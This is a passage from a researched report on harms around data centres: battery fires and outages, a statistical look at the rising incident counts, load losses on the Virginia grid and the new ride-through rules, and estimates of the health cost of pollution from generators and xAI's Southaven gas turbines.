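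The consequences were larger than that first statement suggested. Uptime Institute (2026) traced the fire to a lithium-ion battery room and reported extensive damage, interrupted services and possible loss of data. Business Today's *Delhi data centre fire raises fears of data loss, disrupts cloud services* (2026) reported that nineteen days after the fire, customers who had stored critical data at the site still feared they had lost it. The cause of the battery fire is not publicly known.

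Google, one of the customers, kept network equipment in the building, and safety systems shut it down. The Pioneer's *Google Cloud services hit by disruptions after fire at Delhi data centre* (2026) describes slow and intermittent connections in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai while Google rerouted traffic. The partial loss of service lasted at least a week. Some of the rerouted traffic may well have gone to AI services, but no published account reports AI training or AI accelerators in the burnt rooms.

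In late 2025 a chiller failed at a CyrusOne data centre after workers made a procedural error while maintaining the cooling system. The site housed trading systems for CME, an operator of futures exchanges. The 11-hour outage disrupted major financial markets, according to Donnellan and colleagues, who record no injuries and no AI workload. Like the fire in Daejeon, this failure began during maintenance, when workers are handling the equipment that protects the site. Of the operators in Uptime's survey who had suffered a significant outage, 87 per cent thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

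Hot weather can also strain cooling systems. The risk consultancy XDI analysed about 41 data centres planned in India, including their exposure to extreme heat, according to Business Today's *Why are data centres planned in India facing a global risk* (2026). The analysis identifies hazards at sites that mostly do not exist yet, so it provides less evidence of actual failures than the CME case.

Large data centre fires happened before the current AI boom. On 10 and 11 March 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged others beside it. Uptime Institute's *Learning from the OVHcloud data center fire* called it extremely uncommon for such a fire to burn out of control at a large site. All the data centres there stopped working for days, and OVHcloud decided not to restart a second, badly damaged one, according to the trade publication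 DCD. Customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere faced the same problem as the South Korean government did four years later. OVHcloud sold general web hosting and cloud computing from the site, and these accounts do not connect the fire to AI.

Only one entry in Uptime's list of ten major outages in 2025 records deaths. It describes a fire at a telephone exchange in Cairo, not an AI facility, that killed and injured people and disrupted emergency communications. The suspected cause was an electrical fault.

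### Why AI sites might differ

Data centres built only for AI may fail more or less often than the sites above, even if they use the same batteries. Donnellan and colleagues leave these data centres out of their main analysis because most opened only recently and their designs vary widely. They say the causes and frequency of failures there are not yet well understood.

Some large training sites were built quickly, with little backup equipment and designs similar to those of cryptocurrency mines. Newer sites seem to have more protection. A developer may reasonably accept less backup for training than for a public service, because a power cut during training mainly destroys the developer's own unfinished work. A power cut at a data centre serving users could interrupt a hospital or a bank. Low reliability at a training site is therefore a poor measure of danger to the public, although a battery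 fire there could still injure workers and firefighters.

AI may also raise the risk at ordinary data centres. Demand for generators, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies is so high that some builders buy used parts or turn to suppliers with no track record in the industry. Donnellan and colleagues say these purchases are believed to have contributed to several failures, but they name no sites. Frequent swings in the power draw of AI chips could add wear to the same equipment.

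### Are fires becoming more common?

The Energy Incident Register, a public list compiled from news stories and other open sources, recorded eight data-centre incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to about mid-October, ServerNews reported. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* first drew attention to the figures. They suggest a sharp rise, but they combine fires with power failures, so they do not show that fires alone have doubled.

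Chance is an unlikely explanation for the jump from eight to 20. Suppose that the true rate was the same in both years and that the incidents were independent. Each of the 28 incidents was then equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 20 or more fell in 2025 is

P(X ≥ 20) = [C(28,20) + C(28,21) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.018,

where C(28,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 incidents out of 28. A jump this large would therefore happen about 1.8 per cent of the time.

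The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the register had missed three incidents in 2024, the comparison would be 20 out of 31, and the probability would rise to 7.5 per cent. The assumption of equal rates also ignores growth. If more data centres and better reporting together made an entry in the register 50 per cent more likely in 2025, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of 20 or more of the 28 incidents falling in that year, even if no individual data centre had become more dangerous.

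The register's count depends heavily on how hard its editors search. Soon after the first report, the total grew from 93 incidents to 174, but the number from 2024 onwards rose only from 47 to 50, so nearly all the additions were older events. The averages below assume that both versions of the list begin in 2010.

| | First reported | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents before 2024 | 46 | 124 |
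| Incidents from 2024 onwards | 47 | 50 |
| Yearly average before 2024 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Yearly average from 2024 onwards | about 17 | about 18 |

Incidents had become about five times as frequent according to the first set of figures, but only about twice as frequent after the revision, which also made the eight incidents of 2024 look like an ordinary year's total. More searching could shrink the difference further. An older tally in DCD's *How frequent are data center fires and how damaging* lists four fires in each of its peak years, 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2018.

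For 53 of the first 93 incidents, the published sources also did not identify the equipment responsible. UPS systems and battery rooms accounted for 22 of the rest and backup generators for 15. Entries can be based on little evidence. Energy Incident Register's *Transformer fire forces early closure of Beaver Valley Mall* (2026), about a shopping centre, relies on a single news story that quotes a pizza outlet's Facebook post. The register describes its work as "descriptive, not investigative".

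Early reports can also be wrong about which component caused a fire. The first reports of a May 2025 fire in a UPS room in Hillsboro, Oregon, said that batteries were involved, but investigators later traced it to an electrical power cabinet, according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026).

### What operators report

Uptime avoids some of these problems by surveying operators directly, including those whose failures never made the news. In 2025, half of 754 respondents said their organisation had suffered a significant outage in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe. Power problems caused 45 per cent of the most recent significant outages, down from 54 per cent a year earlier, but only 96 operators answered that question.

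These results are consistent with the register, because outages can become rarer at each site while their total number grows, if companies build sites fast enough. The survey also dates from the second quarter of 2025, before the fire in Daejeon, and each answer covers three years, so a sudden change would take time to appear. Uptime's separate count of publicly reported outages rose only from 119 in 2024 to 122 in 2025, which is weak evidence against the idea that the press began to report far more data-centre trouble in general.

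Fires follow a different trend from outages as a whole. In 2022 Uptime Institute found that fires were not increasing relative to the number of data centres. By 2026 Donnellan and colleagues had seen a gradual rise in major fires and considered lithium-ion UPS batteries a clear contributing factor, but they cautioned that the rapid construction of new sites might explain part of the rise. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, similarly interprets the failures in its grid-battery database relative to installed battery capacity. For data centres, the useful figure would be fires per thousand battery-years, separated by battery type and age, but neither the register nor Uptime publishes one.

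Some harm is missing from both sources. Uptime's public count excludes events with no noticeable effect on users, so it may leave out a major fire in a building that has not yet opened. One such fire, at an Amazon data-centre construction site in New Carlisle, Indiana, put two people in hospital, according to DCD.

### Physical attacks

The register's data-centre list also includes war damage. In 2026 strikes hit data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir belonging to Yandex, a Russian search company that also develops AI. The register counts both events along with accidental fires and power failures, so anyone using the total to judge battery safety would have to remove them first. ServerNews names the two places but does not describe the damage or the services that users lost, so the entries provide little evidence about harm to the public.

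The label on the OECD monitor's entry about the Iran conflict also gives little information about which cloud facilities in the Gulf were hit or how their customers were affected.

An attack can defeat precautions that work against accidents. Cloud companies spread their services across separate buildings so that one fire does not stop everything. This protects customers as long as failures at different buildings are independent, but an attacker can choose to hit the main site and its backup in the same week. Sasovo and Vladimir are in different regions of Russia, too far apart for an ordinary fire or local power cut to affect both. Some proposals for deterring rival AI projects depend on this vulnerability.

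Attackers can disrupt a data centre without reaching the building. Cables outside data centres were the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025, at more than double their long-term average. Donnellan and colleagues mention sabotage as one possible reason, along with accidents, theft and the weather, but do not say how many cases were deliberate. Criminals trying to extort the British retailer Marks & Spencer encrypted its systems, which stopped its online sales for 46 days at an estimated cost of £300 million but harmed no hardware.

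### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency suffered technical failures within about a week. Email stopped, bank customers faced delays and aircraft stayed on the ground for hours. The US government said there was "zero" indication of a link between the failures or of an attack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said its outage did not stem from AI.

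Some journalists brought AI into the story anyway. The headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) presupposes that AI was involved. The opinion piece *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) raised AI in its headline only as a question. The list of events in the Associated Press story also grew. The first version opened with failures of email, banking and air travel, and an update six days later added a cyberattack on the CIA, plainly a different kind of event.

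A cluster like this can be a coincidence. At the 2025 rate of 122 publicly reported outages a year, there are about 2.3 a week. If they are independent, about one week in 11 will have five or more. Coincidence is much less plausible if all five failures were serious, because Uptime counts only 15 to 20 serious or severe outages in most years. A shared pressure on the organisations would then be a more plausible explanation, even if no single fault connected them.

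Hurried repairs could be such a pressure. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) describes how AI agents find security flaws and companies rush to fix them, which can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. But the AI may have been right about the flaw, and the computers that failed were not part of the equipment it ran on. The outage would be a side effect of using AI, and counting it as an infrastructure harm would stretch the term to cover almost any computer failure.

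## Disturbances on the electricity grid

Data centres can disturb the electricity grid when they act to protect their own computers. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power after a fault on a single power line. Demand on the grid fell suddenly, and power stations were left producing too much electricity. AI data centres can also disturb the grid during normal operation, because their power draw rises and falls rapidly.

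### How a voltage dip removes a large load

At each moment, power stations have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers draw. The power customers draw is called the load. In the United States the current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), which rises and falls with the speed of the generators. If load disappears, the turbines supply the generators with more power than the remaining customers draw, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

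Data centres can remove load very quickly:

1. A high-voltage line short-circuits, for example because a component breaks. Engineers call this a fault.
2. Voltage falls sharply in the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a fraction of a second.
3. UPS equipment at many data centres detects the dip and moves the computers onto batteries.
4. The grid loses all of this load at once. Frequency rises, and so does voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines.
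5. Some data centres return to the grid almost immediately. Others start their generators and stay away for hours.

How a site returns to grid power depends on its equipment. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to reconnect these sites by hand. Other sites have controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute, where it stays until someone reconnects it.

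Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to a rack can be very expensive, so a cautious designer sets the equipment to switch early. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so many sites switch at once when the voltage dips. This is a common-cause failure for the grid, even though every uninterruptible power supply has worked as designed.

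### Six dips in 82 seconds

The best-documented case happened at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated it in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Switches disconnected the line, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it. Reclosing, as this is called, restores service quickly after a temporary fault such as a lightning strike. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip in voltage.

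| Dip | Time after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 42 milliseconds | The arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 66 milliseconds | Both ends of the line reconnected |
| 3 | 15.9 seconds | 58 milliseconds | Second attempt at one end |
| 4 | 21.3 seconds | 50 milliseconds | Second attempt at the other end |
| 5 | 76.2 seconds | 66 milliseconds | Third attempt at the first end |
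| 6 | 81.7 seconds | 59 milliseconds | Third attempt at the other end |

During the dips, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of its normal level. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid, of which roughly 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the controls that count dips. The timing supports this, because the third dip came only 16 seconds after the first. If the equipment had tried to reconnect the line only once, there would have been two dips, and controls set to act at the third would not have disconnected the load.

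The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, so operators switched off capacitor banks, devices that raise local voltage. NERC concluded that neither rise threatened reliability on this occasion. It also found that the customers' own controls, rather than the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of the lost load.

All of the lost load was at data centres, but nobody has published how much of it was running AI. NERC (2026) later reviewed similar losses at cryptocurrency mines, which also disconnected from the grid during faults that the switches had cleared correctly, so the behaviour is not unique to AI.

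### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

On 17 February 2025, another fault in the same part of Virginia removed about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States. NERC gives a figure of 1,800 MW for a February 2025 loss in the eastern grid, apparently the same event. Utility Dive reports that a separate event that month removed 428 MW. NERC counted two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW and many more above 100 MW in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

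The loss of load in July 2026 was more than twice as large as the one in 2024. At 7.56 a.m. a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service. A first group of data centres, drawing 2,970 MW, disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect too. These figures add up to more than the 3,800 MW that PJM gives for the whole event, perhaps because some load had already returned when the second group disconnected. Total load across PJM's territory fell nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

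The two groups show a feedback loop. Losing load raised the voltage, and the higher voltage then caused more load to be lost. This second loss would tend to raise the voltage again, but the loop stopped after one round.

In PJM's presentation *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) called the event the largest load transfer the company had experienced and said the likely cause was the data centres' poor tolerance of voltage changes. Savalia describes a single fault, so the controls that act only after three voltage dips probably do not explain why the first group left the grid. Removing those controls might have prevented most of the loss in 2024 but would not have been enough in 2026.

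### How fast the frequency rises

A short calculation shows why the size of the grid matters. Spinning generators and turbines store energy in their rotation. Call this energy E. It is proportional to the square of the speed, and so to the square of the frequency f. When load of size ΔP disappears, the surplus power initially goes into the rotation:

dE/dt = ΔP

Because E is proportional to f², a 1 per cent rise in frequency requires about 2 per cent more energy:

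dE/dt = (2E / f) × df/dt

Combining the two gives the initial rate at which the frequency rises:

df/dt = ΔP × f / (2E)

If a grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of energy and loses 1,500 MW, its frequency changes at 1,500 × 60 / 400,000, or 0.225 Hz per second. With ten times the stored energy, the rate is one tenth as high. The table applies the formula to the losses in Virginia. Both values for stored energy are illustrative, and the real value changes through the day as generators start and stop.

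| Load lost | Rate with 200,000 MW·s | Rate with 2,000,000 MW·s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,260 MW (third dip, 2024) | 0.189 Hz per second | 0.019 Hz per second |
| 1,500 MW (all of the 2024 event) | 0.225 Hz per second | 0.023 Hz per second |
| 2,970 MW (first group, 2026) | 0.446 Hz per second | 0.045 Hz per second |
| 3,800 MW (all of the 2026 event) | 0.570 Hz per second | 0.057 Hz per second |

NERC's 2024 measurements allow a rough check. At the rates for 1,260 MW, the frequency would rise by the observed 0.047 Hz in 0.25 seconds on the smaller grid and 2.5 seconds on the larger one. Turbine controls generally need a few seconds to cut output by much, so the low peak fits the larger grid better. This is expected, because Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a single synchronised network that covers most of eastern North America.

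Texas runs its own, much smaller grid, where the same loss would raise the frequency faster. Slides from NERC's February conference (NERC, 2026) listed 5,728 MW of large loads already operating there. The disturbances recorded in Texas have so far been milder. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, the regional reliability body, said such problems were still "faint signals", although Savalia notes that the Texas grid operator's count of them has climbed since 2023.

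The formula covers only the first moments after a loss, and it does not cover voltage. Frequency is nearly the same across an entire synchronised grid, so a local loss has less effect on it in a large grid. Voltage can rise steeply in one district while barely changing in the rest of the network. In July 2026, voltage caused the second group of data centres to disconnect, so a low peak in frequency is only limited reassurance.

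### How close the grid came to a blackout

Neither NERC's review of the 2024 event nor PJM's accounts of the 2026 event report a blackout or an injury. In 2024, the grid's frequency peaked at less than 0.1 per cent above normal. In 2026, PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit, while NERC's standards allow 30.

PJM described the 2026 event in increasingly serious terms. In August it reported no significant effects on reliability. In September, when it announced proposed rules, PJM (2026) said only that there had been no "unresolvable" effects, and its head of system operations called such events "unsustainable". In November, when it asked the federal regulator to approve those rules, PJM (2026) wrote of "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". These statements can all be true, because operators can handle a dangerous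 event well. But PJM used its strongest wording when arguing for new powers, and the nine-minute recovery is firmer evidence of what happened than PJM's descriptions.

A similar loss could be more dangerous on a mild night. Operators respond to surplus power by turning generators down, but many would already be running near their minimum output. High voltage can also damage equipment, or cause protective switches to disconnect generators and lines. If enough generators disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage, and operators might have to cut off customers to save the rest of the system. People who depend on electric medical equipment would be at risk, and AI systems could stop too, as the driverless taxis did during San Francisco's power cut.

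The amount of demand that a fault could remove from the grid is growing. PJM says it serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additions by 2030. The event in July 2026 removed more than a third of the present total. The next fault would not necessarily remove the same share of a larger total, because a fault lowers voltage most in the area around it. New sites in Northern Virginia would therefore add more to this risk than the same number of sites spread over several states.

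### Power swings from training

The second kind of disturbance begins inside the data centre, with no fault on the grid. Training a large model takes many short steps. In each step, every accelerator does its share of the arithmetic, which draws a lot of power. The accelerators then exchange results over the network, and many have to wait, so their power draw falls until the next step begins. Cruzes attributes the rapid power swings in AI data centres to this pattern of communication and says it is a challenge for power distribution and backup systems.

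Swings in a site's demand depend more on whether its chips change power together than on how many chips it has. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each alternating between two power levels 500 watts apart. If they all switch together, the site's demand jumps by 50 MW. If each switches at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and total demand typically stays within about 0.08 MW of its average. A data centre that answers unrelated requests from millions of users is closer to the random case, which helps explain why older sites seldom caused this problem.

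How quickly demand rises and falls also matters. Generators joined by long power lines can speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another, in natural cycles that often last between about one and ten seconds. A load that rises and falls in time with one of these cycles could strengthen the oscillation, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. Even a modest change in demand might then have a large effect far from the data centre.

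NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations" that occur within seconds, too quickly for operators to respond as they happen. In another document, NERC (2026) wrote that large data-centre loads in Virginia and Texas had "responded to, and amplified, grid instability". But these statements are about data centres or computing loads in general, so they don't show that AI training caused the oscillations. The argument that training causes oscillations rests mostly on a well-understood mechanism, whereas NERC has timed and measured the sudden losses of load.

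Operators have several ways to smooth the swings, all with drawbacks. Suppose a site's demand alternates every second between 100 MW and 40 MW. Its software could keep demand at 100 MW by giving the waiting chips pointless calculations, but this would raise average consumption from 70 MW to 100 MW, an increase of 43 per cent. A battery could instead supply 30 MW during the busy seconds and absorb 30 MW during the quiet ones, keeping the draw from the grid at a constant 70 MW. This would waste far less energy but wear the battery, which would charge and discharge 43,200 times a day, or nearly 16 million times a year. Each of these shallow cycles would do much less damage than a full one.

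### Worn batteries, generators and coolers

The Bloomberg story *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, August 2026) reported that this kind of strain was already shortening the life of backup batteries, generators and cooling equipment, and making some of it break down. Amber Villegas-Williamson, a consultant at the Uptime Institute, compared the effect to over-revving a car's engine. Shannon Miller, the founder of Mainspring Energy, said that a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as Boston and that half of this demand can switch on and off every few seconds.

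Neither statement is a measurement. Villegas-Williamson's employer advises many data centres, so she may well know of failures, but her comparison includes no failure rate. Miller's company works on local power systems for data centres and could gain customers if operators worry about unstable demand. The claim could still be true, but this interest is a reason to ask for data. The most useful study would compare batteries of the same model and age at AI sites and ordinary sites, recording how many failed and how often each had cycled.

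At first, early wear costs the operator money. It endangers other people if a worn battery catches fire, or if a generator fails to start at a data centre that serves a hospital. Malik's account gives reason to look for such cases, but it is mainly about costs and reliability.

### Ride-through rules

The main remedy for sudden load losses is to require data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances, staying connected while the grid recovers. Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem because their electronics disconnected them during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those generators in 2019. Savalia points out that mandatory standards eventually followed, and expects the same for data centres.

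NERC also began with voluntary measures. In September 2025, it issued an alert after losses that planning studies had not predicted, as NERC (2026) acknowledged. According to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, the alert covered rapid changes in demand within a minute and recovery after a disturbance. Grid companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads.

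NERC's definitions may be part of the reason. Planners must normally show that a routine fault will not cut off customers elsewhere on the grid, but load that customers disconnect themselves does not count as cut off. A planning study could therefore meet the standard without accounting for the possibility that a gigawatt of data-centre load might disconnect.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was the third at this level in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert set out seven actions for grid companies, including testing new sites with voltages 10 per cent above and below normal where possible, installing instruments that record disturbances, and setting up direct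 communication with data centres. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

The alert also asks planners to find out what each site does, such as AI training, answering AI users' requests, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. If they collect this information and investigators can use it, future reviews could estimate AI's share of a lost load. For studying training, the recording instruments would be more useful than each site's maximum rate of change in load, which the alert requests in megawatts per minute. A site whose load swings up and down every two seconds may show almost no change over a full minute.

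On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), states that computing loads had "caused or contributed to" grid instability in multiple disturbances. These first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027.

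Texas's ride-through rule took effect on 1 August 2026, ahead of proposals from NERC and PJM. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both submitted their proposals to the federal regulator in November. PJM wants its ride-through requirements to apply from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, while existing sites would have at least a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if the data centres had followed them.

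Riding through a grid disturbance may be difficult for some older sites. Savalia thinks some can comply by adjusting settings, but others would need changes that take several years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. Riding through also lets a disturbance travel further into the building, which shifts some risk from the grid back to the computers. Savalia still favours the change, partly because each large loss of load strengthens the political case against data centres.

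The size threshold could leave another gap. NERC's draft criteria in the spring covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the standards that passed a final industry vote in October would apply only from 50 MW, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). PJM also chose 50 MW. A higher threshold spares smaller companies the cost of compliance, but the danger comes from many sites reacting together. Thirty neighbouring data centres of 40 MW each would all fall below the threshold, yet together they could remove 1,200 MW of demand from the grid, almost as much as disconnected at the third dip in 2024.

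PJM's current proposal would keep data centres connected during a fault. It would do little about the swings in demand caused by AI training, because PJM has postponed limits on how quickly a site may change its demand.

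## Air pollution, water, noise and heat around data centres

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers burn gas in turbines near the site instead. Data centres on the grid cause pollution at power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and many also keep diesel generators. Instruments can measure the pollutants in the air, but a heart attack brought on by polluted air looks like any other, so researchers have to estimate the resulting deaths with models. Every published death toll from data centres therefore depends on assumptions.

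### How a health model works

The models deal mainly with fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and travel deep into the lungs. Burning fuel releases some of them directly. It also releases nitrogen oxides (NOx) and sulphur dioxide, gases that form more fine particles as they drift. A model traces the harm in six steps:

1. Fuel burned: how much gas, coal or diesel the generators use, often inferred from the electricity they produce.
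2. Emissions: the fuel or electricity multiplied by an emission factor. A turbine producing 100 MW at 0.46 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour emits 46 kilograms an hour.
3. Dispersion: where the wind carries the pollutants, and how they react on the way.
4. Change in concentration: the extra micrograms of fine particles in each cubic metre of air (µg/m³) where people live.
5. Change in death rate: how much more often people die where the air is dirtier, according to studies that followed large groups for years.
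6. Money value: the deaths multiplied by a sum that economists derive from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying.

The formula for the fifth step is:

extra deaths = baseline death rate × population × (1 − e^(−β × change in concentration))

The number β sets how steeply the death rate rises with pollution. If the rate is 8 per cent higher for every 10 µg/m³ of fine particles, β is ln(1.08) / 10, or about 0.0077. In a city of one million people where 0.8 per cent die each year, there are 8,000 deaths a year. A rise of 0.1 µg/m³ then gives:

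8,000 × (1 − e^(−0.0077 × 0.1)) ≈ 6 extra deaths a year

If each death is valued at $11 million, which is typical in US studies, the six deaths amount to about $66 million in damage a year. They would not be detectable in the city's records, because chance alone moves a yearly total of 8,000 deaths up or down by about 90. The formula is nearly linear for such small changes, so an emissions estimate that is double the true figure would roughly double the estimated deaths.

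### Estimates for all US data centres

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to every data centre in the contiguous United States. The paper is better known by its earlier title, *The Unpaid Toll*. It used COBRA, a simplified model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to estimate the effects of both power plants and backup generators.

| Year and scenario | Deaths per year (range) | Health cost | Share of the health cost of all US stationary fuel burning |
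|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion | 1.3% |
| 2028, low growth | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion | 2.0% |
| 2028, high growth | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion | 3.5% |

The ranges come from COBRA's low and high settings, which use different values of β. In the example city, those values would give between five and nine extra deaths instead of six. The ranges leave out uncertainty about the emissions themselves, and that uncertainty may be larger. COBRA's emissions data reflect regulations as they stood in May 2018, and Han and colleagues warn that later changes could matter substantially. They describe the national burden as modest, but the cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average. Several badly affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

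The figures cover all computing. If AI used about 15 to 20 per cent of US data-centre electricity in 2023, the share VU Amsterdam estimated for the world in 2024, it would account for roughly 65 to 85 of the 433 deaths.

The model assigns power-plant emissions to data centres in proportion to their electricity use, so data centres that use 10 per cent of a region's electricity are assigned 10 per cent of its power-plant emissions. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, argue that marginal emissions, the change caused by additional demand, are a better guide to the effect of new data centres. Suppose a region gets half its electricity from nuclear plants, which already run at full power, and half from gas. Gas plants would have to supply all the electricity for a new data centre, so its marginal emissions per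 unit of electricity would be twice the regional average. In a region with many old coal plants, extra demand met by new gas plants could cause less pollution than the average suggests. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to divide up existing pollution, but it can mislead anyone deciding whether to build a data centre.

The model also omits gas plants built to serve a single data centre, which Han and colleagues considered too rare to affect a national total. That assumption is quickly becoming outdated, as US gas capacity in development to power data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189,000 MW.

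### Backup generators

Based on emission factors that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid compiled, a diesel generator without pollution controls emits about 15 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, some 45 times as much as an efficient gas plant. Backup generators cause little of the modelled damage only because they seldom run. Operators often test them for 10 to 20 hours a year, and in 2023 the generators at Virginia's data centres emitted about 7 per cent of what their permits allowed.

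Han and colleagues assumed that backup generators at Virginia's data centres emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow. On that basis, they attributed 13 to 19 deaths a year to the generators, at a cost of $220–300 million. If the generators emitted the full permitted amount, the cost would be $2.2–3.0 billion. A state report found that a data centre could reach its annual limit "within a few days" during a long outage.

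Grid disturbances could cause air pollution when data centres switch to diesel backup generators. In July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia moved 3,800 MW of demand to backup power. If diesel engines without emission controls had supplied all of it for one hour, they would have emitted about 58 tonnes of NOx. Many of the sites probably ran on batteries instead, and newer engines emit less, but nobody has published measurements of the air near these sites during the event.

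### xAI's turbines in Southaven

The best evidence about pollution from a single AI site concerns xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power the Colossus 2 data centre. This fleet is larger than the Memphis one in Incident 1144 and had 69 turbines by August 2026. By July 2026, Colossus 2 had roughly 770,000 GPUs and needed nearly 1,000 MW for computing, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026).

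Only 14 of the turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which passes the exhaust and some ammonia over a catalyst that turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the turbines without SCR generated 78 per cent of the fleet's electricity between April and July 2026 but emitted 98 per cent of its NOx.

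Mississippi's environmental regulator exempted the turbines from air permits in July 2025. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026. By July 2026, xAI had installed 59 turbines without federal clean-air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026).

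The state's rules for a permanent power plant on the same site are far stricter than those for the temporary turbines. The plant's March 2026 permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of NOx on all 41 turbines. For the temporary fleet, state officials and xAI's subsidiary agreed an order in July that barred new turbines and set a removal date for each existing one, but did not limit total emissions. A September amendment let most turbines without SCR stay until some time between March and July 2027. Because the cleaner turbines must be removed by the end of 2026, Qiang and colleagues calculate that the remaining fleet's emission rate will be about 16 per cent higher in January than in December.

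On 30 October 2026 a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. She ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI had argued that it relied on the regulator's advice. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but held that this did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's claim that such citizen lawsuits are unconstitutional. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The ruling lets the case continue but awards neither. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had not commented publicly on the ruling by 1 November.

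The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June, when the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 19 October, the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. The security argument is about the value of the computing, not whether the turbines pollute. It would also be a weak reason to leave out selective catalytic reduction (SCR), since turbines with SCR can power the same computers.

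### What satellites measured

NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the nitrogen oxides, over North America every hour in daylight. Qiang and colleagues compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. To remove the usual seasonal changes, they compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. NO2 near the turbines rose by about half between April and July 2026, and the increase in August and September was 2.4 times as large.

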